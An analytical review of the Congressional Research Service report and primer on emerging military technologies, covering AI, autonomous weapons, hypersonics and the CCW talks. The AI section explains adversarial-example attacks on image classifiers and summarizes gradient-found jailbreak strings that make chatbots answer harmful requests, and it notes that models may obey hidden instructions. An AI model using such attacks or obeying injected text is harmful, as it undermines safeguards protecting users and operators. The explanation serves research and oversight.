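# The Congressional Research Service report "Emerging Military Technologies: Background and Issues for Congress"

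## What are the report and the primer, and how have they been updated?

*Emerging Military Technologies: Background and Issues for Congress* is a survey of six technologies by Kelley M. Sayler of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff that serves the US Congress. CRS published the first version of the report (catalog number R46458) in July 2020. Sayler's much shorter paper, *Defense Primer: Emerging Technologies* (the primer, catalog number IF11105), has covered the same six technologies since February 2019.

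Two of the six technologies, artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, are familiar from civilian life. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can identify and engage a target without manual human control. Hypersonic weapons fly at least five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way to a target. Directed energy weapons, such as lasers and high-powered microwaves, damage or disable targets with concentrated electromagnetic energy. Quantum technology applies quantum physics to computing, communication and sensing.

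CRS updated the primer on 13 November 2026, more than two and a half years after the latest known version of the report, dated 22 February 2024.

### CRS and its rules

CRS is part of the Library of Congress and works for the members and committees of both chambers of Congress. In the disclaimer in Sayler's *Emerging Military Technologies* (2024), it calls itself "nonpartisan shared staff" that operates "solely at the behest of and under the direction of Congress."

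Because CRS answers to both parties in Congress, it does not let its analysts recommend policies. If they took a side on a ban on autonomous weapons, for example, they would lose the trust of members on the other side. They set out the options and the arguments, and leave the choice to members of Congress.

As is typical, CRS's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports opposing views on hypersonic weapons without choosing between them. Some analysts, Sayler writes, think these weapons raise the risk of miscalculation, because they arrive quickly and their flight path hides their target. Others think they change little, since China and Russia can already overwhelm US missile defenses with salvos of intercontinental ballistic missiles. The trade publication Army Recognition, in *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won* (2026), noticed that the January 2026 primer also avoids taking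 sides. Sayler still uses judgment under the rule when she decides which analysts to cite, and a phrase like "some analysts have suggested" can bring a proposal to Congress's attention without CRS endorsing it.

For most of its history, CRS wrote only for Congress. Members could share reports, and outside groups posted the ones they could get, but the public had no official collection. In the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2018, Congress ordered the Library of Congress to put the reports online, and the public site opened that September. CRS reports have no copyright in the United States, so copies and summaries are now common on the web. CRS cautions in its disclaimer that outsiders should use a report only to understand what the agency has told Congress.

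Sayler's other work covers most of the same technologies. Her 2024 further reading list includes her own papers on US policy toward LAWS, hypersonic weapons and quantum technology, and one on directed energy that she coordinated. Earlier lists include her report on AI and national security. For biotechnology she cites colleagues, first Marcy Gallo and others on the gene-editing tool CRISPR and later Todd Kuiken on synthetic biology. The two overviews therefore largely condense more detailed CRS papers, which readers can use to check specific points.

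### How the two documents are built

The first version of CRS's *Emerging Military Technologies* (2020) had 31 pages and 179 footnotes. By February 2024 the report had grown to 39 pages and 229 footnotes but kept the same structure. Each chapter covers one technology and describes, in order, what it is, what the United States, China and Russia are doing with it, what international institutions are doing about it, and what questions Congress might ask.

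The quantum chapter is a fair example of Sayler's method. She begins with possible military uses, such as navigation without GPS, and the main obstacle, which is that tiny movements or temperature changes can disrupt fragile quantum states. She then discusses the three countries. She gives international institutions only one sentence because she finds none with a formal initiative on the subject. One of her closing questions is whether the military applications are mature enough to justify current funding.

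The country sections are uneven in length. In the quantum chapter, the United States gets about two pages and Russia gets one three-sentence paragraph. This must be partly because more evidence is available on American programs, which are documented in statutes, budget documents and official studies. Sayler says that open sources contain little on how Russia might apply quantum research to its military.

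Sayler follows the six technologies with a chapter on their implications for warfighting, which she calls "difficult—if not impossible—to predict." Swarms of cheap, coordinated drones could favor the attacker by overwhelming defenses, while directed energy weapons would favor the defender if they can shoot drones down at low cost. She concludes that the advantage could shift between attacker and defender several times over the coming decades. She also considers how the technologies might combine. Quantum computers, for instance, could improve machine learning and so make autonomous weapons more sophisticated. She discusses failures as well, noting that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could go on engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

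The final chapter covers problems common to all six technologies: funding, management, personnel, acquisition, protection against theft, regulation and oversight. On oversight, Sayler notes that in 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which provided expert technical studies, and has debated whether to replace it ever since. The loss of that office helps explain why people read surveys like hers.

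The primer is part of CRS's In Focus series, whose papers run to about two pages. It gives each technology a few paragraphs. It does not systematically compare countries, and it has no warfighting chapter or set of questions after each technology. The June 2021 version of CRS's *Defense Primer* closed with three issues for Congress, on the balance of funding, a possible technology strategy and the workforce, but these were gone by December.

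The primer also has no footnotes, so when Sayler attributes the fielding of a Russian missile to "open-source reporting," readers have to go to the longer papers to find out whose reporting she means.

### Why these six technologies

Sayler begins the report by explaining that the US military has long relied on having better technology than its opponents, but that new technology now comes largely from commercial companies and spreads fast. In 2014, Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, warned that this threatened the traditional American advantage. The Department of Defense (DOD) responded that year with the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to exploit emerging technologies along with new tactics and concepts for using them. The first two "offsets" were nuclear weapons and precision-guided munitions.

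DOD's 2018 National Defense Strategy named AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy, hypersonics, biotechnology, advanced computing and the analysis of very large data sets. From the 2022 strategy, she picks out AI, autonomy, biotechnology, quantum science and space technologies.

Neither list matches the six technologies Sayler covers. The 2018 list, as she quotes it, omits quantum technology, and her summary of the 2022 list omits hypersonics and directed energy. Together the lists include all six, but they also include space and robotics, which don't get chapters. Sayler calls her technologies "selected" but doesn't explain how she chose them.

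The primer's six technologies have never changed, but the source it credits for them has changed four times, which makes it doubtful that any one strategy produced the list. In the first version, CRS's *Defense Primer* (2019), Sayler credited senior defense and intelligence officials. In June 2021 she credited national strategy documents and a bipartisan congressional task force on the future of defense. That December, a later CRS *Defense Primer* (2021) credited both the 2018 strategy and senior officials, and CRS's *Defense Primer* (2022) cited the new strategy in place of the 2018 one. The opening lines of the November 2026 version, which Targeted News Service reproduced, again mention only the officials.

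More likely, the list follows the way Congress and DOD had already divided up the subject. In the fiscal year 2020 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, Congress defined emerging technology with a list that covers all six and adds only robotics and large-scale data analysis. DOD had separate principal directors for AI and autonomy, hypersonic weapons, directed energy, biotechnology and quantum technology, among other fields. An overview organized the same way is convenient for a committee that has to question those officials.

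DOD's own priorities have moved since then. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that he had inherited fourteen "critical technology areas," too many for real prioritization, and had cut them to six. As he lists them in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), they are applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics. (His title is Under Secretary of War, since the administration has also called DOD the Department of War since September 2025.)

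Five of these have obvious counterparts in Sayler's list, though they are often narrower than hers. Biomanufacturing is mostly about making materials and securing supply chains, while her biotechnology chapter also covers biological weapons and modifying human beings. In quantum technology, Michael puts sensing and atomic clocks first because they could soon replace GPS where an enemy jams it, while the primer starts with encryption and code-breaking. Neither CRS document has an equivalent for contested logistics, which means supplying forces under attack.

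LAWS are not a separate item on Michael's list. He is deciding where DOD should put its money and people, and for that purpose autonomy is a feature of many systems. Sayler is writing for legislators, who may have to decide whether a weapon should be allowed to select and attack targets by itself, so it makes sense to treat LAWS as a separate subject.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, covers a wider range of technologies than the CRS report. It lists twelve "key enabling technologies" for the battlefield. AI and autonomy share one entry, and directed energy and hypersonics have one each. No entry names quantum technology, although it could fit under future computing, sensing or navigation. The strategy discusses biotechnology separately, as a means of countering biological weapons. Many of the other entries, including semiconductors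 and nuclear energy, have no chapter in the CRS report, though Sayler does discuss semiconductors as a supply-chain problem.

The most serious omission is space. The White House names space, undersea warfare and AI as its three priority areas for battlefield dominance, and Sayler cites space technologies in her summary of the 2022 strategy. The six are a stable set of subjects for oversight, and most still overlap with official priorities, but they aren't a ranking of what the US government now cares about most.

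### The versions and what changed in them

LegiStorm, a company that tracks Congress, lists the revisions of Sayler's *Defense Primer* (2024) up to November of that year. For the report, the unofficial archive EveryCRSReport.com keeps marked-up comparisons of successive texts, such as the one that sets Sayler's *Emerging Military Technologies* (2022) against the version of February 2024. These are the known dates:

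| Year | The report (R46458) | The primer (IF11105) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 12 February (first version), 23 October, 19 December |
| 2020 | 17 July (first version), 4 August, 10 November | 30 November |
| 2021 | 21 October, 10 November | 8 June, 30 September, 21 December |
| 2022 | 6 April, 1 November | 14 November |
| 2024 | 22 February | 30 January, 4 November |
| 2026 | | 6 January, 13 November |

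Some revisions were substantial. *Emerging Military Technologies* still divided AI into two categories in April 2022, but had three by February 2024. The primer had no such categories in December 2021. In its next version, from November 2022, Sayler introduced all three and cut the passage on deep fakes, the realistic forgeries of images, sound and video that AI can produce.

Corrections to the primer could be slow. In 2019 Sayler included a paragraph on quantum radar, which in theory might make stealth aircraft easier to track. That October the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises DOD, concluded that quantum radar would offer the department no improvement. The paragraph was still in the December version of the CRS *Defense Primer*, the last of 2019. By June 2021 Sayler had removed it and rewritten the whole quantum section around the board's findings. Six months later she restored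 most of the older wording, but not the paragraph on radar.

The report grew as new text was inserted, and some older passages were not revised to match. In the February 2024 version, Sayler writes that DOD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center "maintains" a software platform, then reports that DOD ordered the creation of a successor to the center in December 2021. A footnote lists a reporting requirement that "is to expire on December 27, 2023," a date already two months past. The cover date is that of the latest change anywhere in the text, and individual sentences may be years older.

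No version of the report later than February 2024 has been found, but one may exist, since archives can be out of date. In June 2026, EveryCRSReport.com still had the November 2024 primer, five months after CRS had replaced it.

The newest primer is also hard to check, because Targeted News Service gives only its first lines in English. A Russian translation of a large part appeared in the newspaper *Zavtra* on 20 November 2026, in an article by Vladimir Ovchinsky, *Важнейшие технологии для обороны и разведки* (2026) ("The most important technologies for defense and intelligence"). The translation is useful as a lead but is a poor source for quotations. It calls Russia's Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile in the 2024 English text, a "shaped-charge" missile system, and Ovchinsky adds a comment of his own to the passage on AI. Allowing for these problems, the revision looks light. The six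 technologies are the same, and much of the wording matches the 2024 version. The clearest change is that China has now reportedly fielded a hypersonic cruise missile, which Sayler had said it might do in 2025.

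## What do they say about AI and autonomous weapons, and does it hold up?

Sayler begins the AI chapter of the February 2024 report by saying that the US government has no official definition of AI. She writes that policymakers generally use the term to mean "a computer system capable of human-level cognition." She then sorts AI into three categories. Narrow AI can do only the specific task its developers trained it to do. General AI could do a broad range of tasks, including some it had no specific training for. Artificial superintelligence, a term she takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would greatly outperform people in almost every field. She writes that the last two do not exist yet and may never. The primer gives a shorter version of the same scheme.

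### What AI could do for a military, and how it could fail

The United States and its competitors are building narrow AI into intelligence and surveillance, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, and self-driving vehicles. Sayler expects AI to have three main advantages. It can react faster than systems that wait for an operator, cope with exponential growth in data, and let drones coordinate in swarms. She doesn't mention until the later chapter on warfighting that a faster pace of combat could be destabilizing.

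In that chapter she treats AI as an "enabling technology" for the others. Besides pairing it with quantum computing, she suggests that AI could be combined with 5G to support virtual training environments, and with biotechnology to create brain-computer interfaces that improve human thinking or control prosthetic limbs and robots. These ideas are at very different stages. People with paralysis moved robotic arms through brain implants as early as 2012, while Sayler's own quantum chapter cites an official finding that quantum computing is still at an early stage.

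The first risk she lists is bias. Face recognition programs have made racially skewed errors because their training images lacked diversity, and similar errors in a weapon could kill the wrong people. The concern is sound, though the two articles she cites for it date from 2016 and 2018. She then discusses unpredictable failures, such as misidentifying a panda, and deepfakes.

An adversary could use deepfakes to spread false news, erode public trust or blackmail officials in a "gray zone" conflict, short of declared war. Some analysts want social media platforms to label and authenticate content, for example by having users identify when and where they made it. Others reply that such rules would burden platforms and might violate free speech, and that public education would do more good. Sayler leaves out the obvious wartime example of such an operation. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video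 on a Ukrainian news site in which Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, appeared to tell his troops to surrender. The video was crude and fooled few people.

The primer covers risk in less detail. Sayler cut the old passage on deepfakes about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in the November 2024 version, bias is the only example CRS gives of what could go wrong. Neither document covers two typical failures of language models: they state falsehoods confidently, and they may obey instructions hidden in a text they are reading. An intelligence officer who uses a model to summarize captured documents should probably worry about both.

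### Is there really no official definition?

Congress has written at least two definitions of AI. One, in section 238(g) of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, lists five kinds of system that count as AI. These include any system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets" and systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning or physical action. In the same section, Congress told the secretary of defense to define AI for the department within a year.

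The second definition is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code. It defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." President Biden adopted this wording in Executive Order 14110, which Sayler cites in the same chapter, as did President Trump in a January 2025 order.

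In Sayler's defense, Congress wrote each definition for a particular law, and agencies still use both. Sayler could accurately have written that the government has no single definition. But "no official definition" is wrong, and it could lead a congressional aide to draft a new definition without looking at the existing ones.

"Human-level cognition" is a worse problem, because neither law requires it. A program that predicts when an engine part will fail is AI under both laws, and Sayler counts predictive maintenance among DOD's AI projects, but nobody would say the program has human-level cognition. Taken literally, her definition would exclude all narrow AI, the only kind she thinks exists. *Defense Primer Emerging Technologies* already used the phrase in December 2019, when it said AI "generally refers to" a system with human-level cognition. Sayler later attributed the usage to policymakers,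 but in the 2024 report she doesn't cite any who use it. She may have meant tasks that normally require human thought, which would be close to what Congress wrote.

### Does general AI exist?

Judging by the Russian text that Ovchinsky published, Sayler still claimed in the November 2026 primer that general AI does not yet exist and may never exist. This is hard to defend under her own definition, which requires only that general AI perform a broad range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and sets no standard for how well.

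Language models began to fit that description years ago. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that GPT-3 could translate, unscramble words and do simple arithmetic, though unevenly, when given a few examples of the task in its prompt and no further training. Today's models write software, analyze images, prove theorems and carry out long projects. They aren't narrow AI in Sayler's sense, and she has no other category for them.

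The military also uses commercial AI models. In July 2025 DOD awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it opened a platform called GenAI.mil to its workforce, starting with Google's Gemini. The primer doesn't mention that soldiers and civilians might be using the same model.

Sayler's best defense is that experts have no agreed test of general AI. OpenAI's charter sets a high bar, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale. They placed the chatbots of the time at the lowest level of general AI, "emerging," and reserved the next level for systems that match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. With a strict enough definition, CRS can accept everything that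 current models do and still deny that they are general AI, but it should then state that definition.

"May never" also gets little support from the source she cites, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom combined several surveys that asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. That doesn't rule out "never," but most of those experts didn't expect it.

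The choice of category matters for oversight. DOD can test a narrow system on its one task, but with a general-purpose model, officials also have to decide which of its many possible uses to test, and users will find others.

### The panda and the gibbon

Sayler illustrates unpredictable failure with an AI system that correctly identified a picture of a panda. Researchers added "random distortion" too faint for people to notice, and the system then labeled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

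The result is real, but the distortion was not random. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy calculated it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using this formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's internal settings. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows how the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The researchers kept only the gradient's sign, up or down, and moved every value by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that made the answer worse. They set ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The model was only 57.7% confident that the original picture showed a panda. When given the pattern of signs alone, it answered "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

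Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have an average size of m, the total shifts by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. A color picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so if the weights are similar in size, the calculated changes shift the total nearly 400 times as far as random ones typically would.

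Whether the distortion is random or calculated matters for military use. If random distortion could make a system mistake a panda for a gibbon, dust or a poor camera might make it misidentify a tank, and ordinary field tests would reveal the problem. A calculated distortion requires an opponent, so a system could pass every ordinary test and still be open to attack. Sayler does warn that adversaries could exploit such weaknesses to disrupt targeting, and that warning fits the experiment better than her description of it does.

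An enemy may be able to fool a weapon's image classifier even though they can rarely edit the pixels it receives or look up its gradients. Goodfellow and his coauthors noted that an image made to fool one model often fools others. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a classifier misread it from a moving car.

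Defenses have improved but have not solved the problem. The standard defense is to train a model on examples of the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used it to reach about 74% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images, where the best models score close to 100% on unaltered ones. They estimated that with larger models and more training data, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Language models have a similar weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients to find strings of odd characters that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Strings computed on open models also worked on commercial ones.

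### What counts as an autonomous weapon

DOD sorts weapons by what the operator does, whatever the technology inside. In its March 2026 primer on US policy toward LAWS, CRS explains the categories of Directive 3000.09, the DOD rules on autonomy in weapons:

- **Human in the loop:** a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A guided missile that finds its own way to such a target belongs here.
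- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** once someone activates it, the weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator."

Sayler equates LAWS with the last category and contrasts them with supervised weapons. DOD's directive, however, counts supervised weapons as autonomous, since they too can attack without further input. It also uses the term "autonomous weapon system," which covers nonlethal force. So when Sayler writes that the United States "is not known to currently have LAWS," she means weapons without supervision. For more than forty years, the Navy has used the Phalanx gun, which can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles while sailors supervise.

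China and Russia define LAWS differently from the United States. In a 2018 paper that Sayler quotes, China listed five minimum attributes: lethality, no human control at any point in a task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. A weapon that could be switched off would not meet this definition. Hardly any military would want a weapon that did, so China gives up little by supporting a ban on using LAWS (though not on developing them). Russia's definition covers "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat or support missions with no operator involvement beyond the decision to deploy them. It is broader than the American definition in that it includes support missions, but it excludes munitions.

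Whether the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives at enemy radars, counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. Sayler notes that some analysts think it meets the US one. Russia could exclude it as ordnance, and China could argue that it doesn't qualify because it attacks only radars.

Sayler is less convincing on the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone used in Libya that a United Nations panel called a lethal autonomous weapon in 2021. She doubts that it meets the US definition because the panel described it as "*programmed* to attack targets" (her italics). But every autonomous weapon runs on a program. In the same sentence, the panel said the drones attacked "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition," which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. The panel's evidence for any particular autonomous attack was thin,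 which would have been a better reason for doubt.

Michael Horowitz, who led the DOD office behind the 2023 update of the directive, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University urged lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. They made the case in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. Their approach would suit cases like these, although a treaty that bans any weapons would still need a cutoff.

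### Judgment, control and the Pentagon's review

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). DOD requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Sayler rightly stresses that this is different from manual control. A commander who sends a weapon into a defined area for an hour, knowing what is there and what the weapon will attack, may satisfy the rule without approving each target. The US government argued in 2018 that "appropriate" has to be flexible because defending a ship from missiles and striking a target in a city require different kinds of judgment. But this flexibility leaves the rule without a clear minimum level of human judgment.

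In addition to the standard weapons review, autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need," though DOD must now notify Congress of any waiver.

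DOD must also test these weapons against adversaries who adapt, and repeat the tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. In the 2024 report, Sayler cites the 2023 directive but mistakenly quotes an older version of the testing rule, under which a weapon must finish its attack within the time its commander intended. The current rule, as CRS quotes it in the 2026 paper, also covers the "geographic area" and other operational limits. The difference matters because, for a weapon that searches for its own targets, where it may search is surely as important as how long.

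The directive now also requires AI in these weapons to be consistent with DOD's ethical principles for AI. DOD adopted the five principles in February 2020, on the advice of its Defense Innovation Board. Under these principles, people remain responsible for AI systems (responsible) and take steps to reduce unintended bias (equitable). Staff can understand and audit how a system works (traceable), its uses are well defined and tested (reliable), and people can shut it off if it behaves in unintended ways (governable). Under the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, DOD must stop using AI that violates its framework for these principles until it can fix the problem.

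In the 2024 report, Sayler cites Biden's Executive Order 14110 as a source of standards for safe AI, which was correct at the time, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The November 2024 primer also cites a framework for AI in national security. The Russian text of the latest primer omits that reference but still cites DOD's strategy for responsible AI.

The primer still relies on General Paul Selva for the view of military leaders. In 2017, as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he told senators that it was not "reasonable for us to put robots in charge" of killing. The debate has changed since then. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Anthropic sought assurances that DOD would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused, and DOD designated the company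 a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Sayler has written a separate CRS paper on the dispute.

### The talks in Geneva

Opponents of lethal autonomous weapons argue that nobody could be held accountable for what the weapons do. They also argue that the weapons could not reliably tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military gain, as the law of war requires. Some also invoke the Martens Clause, a passage in the 1899 Hague Convention that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience." Others doubt the clause's legal force and note that it has never been used to ban a weapon. The United States and Russia argue that autonomous targeting could be more accurate and so spare civilians.

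Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. The United States and Russia opposed a preemptive ban, and the United States proposed a nonbinding code of conduct. In 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

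In the fall of 2026, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed fifteen days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft ready by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Friday the talks had run into overtime and negotiators were considering a nonbinding deal (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). The next morning Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," but left its legal status unsettled (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The United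 States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The convention's 128 members will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, 2026). Sayler's statement that no international law prohibits LAWS therefore still holds.

Her figure for countries that want a preemptive ban has barely changed. It was "approximately 30" in February 2024 and again in March 2026, and "more than 30" in the Russian text of the November primer. Human Rights Watch had already counted 30 in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), including China, which wanted to ban only their use. The number may still be roughly right for a full ban, but by itself it makes the demand for binding rules look much smaller than it is. Halfway through the Geneva conference, the campaign group Stop Killer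 Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Such an instrument could ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so a state can support it without wanting to ban them all.

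## How do they compare the United States, China and Russia?

In the February 2024 report, Sayler judges that the United States leads in developing many of the six technologies, while China and Russia are "making steady progress." Her sources range from a general's Senate testimony to articles in *Popular Mechanics* and reports from Russia's state news agency. Readers usually have to check the footnotes to see what kind of source supports a claim.

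### AI and autonomous weapons

Sayler writes that China is "widely viewed" as the United States' closest competitor in AI, citing a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology companies. She reports that China is developing drone swarms and AI tools for cyber operations, relying mainly on a Chinese government plan and a think-tank study, both from 2017. She adds that the face and language recognition China uses for domestic surveillance could also help it catch spies and find military targets.

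The ranking has held up better than its sources. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. Chinese developers now make the strongest models that anyone can download, though these are some months behind the leading American systems.

The report's main argument about China is that few boundaries separate its companies, universities, military and government. It cites the National Intelligence Law, which requires companies and individuals to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence work." The law is good evidence that the state can demand help, but a comparison of military power needs evidence of how well the Chinese military turns commercial software into working systems, which the law doesn't provide.

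"Emerging Military Technologies" places Russia well behind the United States and China. It cites a 2021 study that ranked Russia 22nd in the world for AI publications, and analysts who think Russia's technology industry is weaker. Other analysts reply that Russia never led in internet technology either, yet became disruptive in cyberspace. Their argument is stronger now because a country can download a capable AI model without having the researchers to build one.

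The sources cited on Russian AI date from 2017 to 2021. Sayler published the report two years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, but she doesn't use the war as evidence. She repeats Russia's goal of making 30% of its military equipment robotic by 2025, which comes from a 2017 magazine article.

Sayler's evidence on autonomous weapons comes mostly from manufacturers' advertising. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, said in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers such as Ziyan advertised weapons as able to select and attack targets by themselves. Sayler rightly says it is unclear whether the Chinese claims are accurate. The Russian company Kalashnikov reportedly built a gun module with similar abilities.

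In its August 2026 strategy, the White House is less specific than she is. It says "potential adversaries" are investing heavily in advanced technology and "actively contesting U.S. leadership in key areas." That passage names no country, so it can't confirm that China is second or that Russia is far behind. US intelligence agencies were more direct in their March 2025 threat assessment, saying China aimed to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

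### How hypersonic weapons work, and who has them

A rocket accelerates a hypersonic glide vehicle to high speed, then releases it to glide through the upper atmosphere to its target. A hypersonic cruise missile flies under power the whole way, and CRS explains that it would use a scramjet, an engine that takes in air as it flies. Both types fly lower than ballistic missiles, which also reach hypersonic speeds.

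Ground radar gives less warning of a vehicle that flies low. If we ignore the slight bending of radar waves, a radar at sea level can detect an object at height h from about √(2Rh + h²) away, where R is the Earth's radius. That is about 3,700 kilometers for a warhead 1,000 kilometers up, but only 800 kilometers for a glide vehicle at 50 kilometers, which would cover that distance in about four minutes at ten times the speed of sound. Satellites can detect the launch, but current ones are poorly suited to tracking the glider afterwards, according to a summary of CRS's work in Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional report examines hypersonic weapons development and strategic implications*.

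Russia's glide vehicle, Avangard, is launched on an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The primer cites "open-source reporting" that Russia fielded it in December 2019, but that reporting probably relies on the Russian military. According to a May 2026 CRS paper, Russia tested Avangard successfully in 2016 and 2018, and its military announced on 27 December 2019 that it had activated two missiles carrying the vehicle.

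For Tsirkon, a cruise missile with a range of roughly 250 to 600 miles, Sayler relies on Russian news reports of tests and a Reuters story about its deployment on a frigate in January 2023. Ukrainian forensic experts provided better evidence in February 2024, when they said they had found Tsirkon debris in Kyiv. Russian announcements without such evidence deserve more caution. Sayler repeats a report that Sarmat, the ICBM meant to eventually carry Avangard, entered combat duty in September 2023. A year later, satellite images showed a large crater where a Sarmat test silo had been.

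China has tested its DF-ZF glide vehicle at least nine times since 2014, and US officials reportedly put its range at about 1,200 miles. Sayler writes that some analysts believe it "could have become operational as early as 2020," though intelligence agencies have not confirmed this. Her source is a 2015 report by a congressional commission, so the belief was a forecast. She understates the evidence, because DOD said in its 2021 report on the Chinese military that China had begun fielding the DF-17, the missile that carries the DF-ZF, in 2020.

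China may also have a glide vehicle that could reach the United States. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators in February 2020 that China was testing one. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that a Chinese rocket had put a glide vehicle into orbit that August, and that the vehicle had then descended toward a target. China said it had tested an ordinary space vehicle.

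CRS's claims about fielding changed as follows:

| Version | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 primer | Glide vehicle expected as early as 2020, cruise missile possible in 2023 | Glide vehicle expected as early as 2020 | Glide vehicle unlikely before 2022 |
| November 2022 primer | Glide vehicle fielded in 2019, cruise missile possible in 2023 | Glide vehicle reportedly fielded, cruise missile possible in 2025 | Glide vehicle unlikely before 2023 |
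| February 2024 report | Both types reportedly deployed | Glide vehicle possibly operational since 2020 | No weapon likely before fiscal year 2025 |
| November 2024 primer | Both types fielded | Glide vehicle reportedly fielded, cruise missile possible in 2025 | None fielded |
| November 2026 primer | Both types fielded | Both types reportedly fielded | None operational |

The forecasts for Russia were accurate, but the American date was repeatedly postponed. Russia announced that Avangard was active eight days after CRS published its December 2019 primer.

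### Is there still no operational US weapon?

The last entry in the table, from the Russian text that Ovchinsky published, was out of date within weeks. The Army's Dark Eagle is a ground-launched glide weapon with a reported range of 1,725 miles. According to CRS's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026), the Army planned to field the first battery in fiscal year 2023. A booster failed in October 2021 before it could release the glider, and a test of the whole missile failed in June 2022. No complete flight test succeeded until 2024. In April 2026, when US officers asked to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran, Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) still described the United States as lagging behind.

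Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the program, then told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the first battery was "fully fielded" and "ready to go." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) carried his remarks on 25 November, twelve days after the primer's date. He is not quoted as saying when the battery became ready, so the primer may have been correct when CRS issued it.

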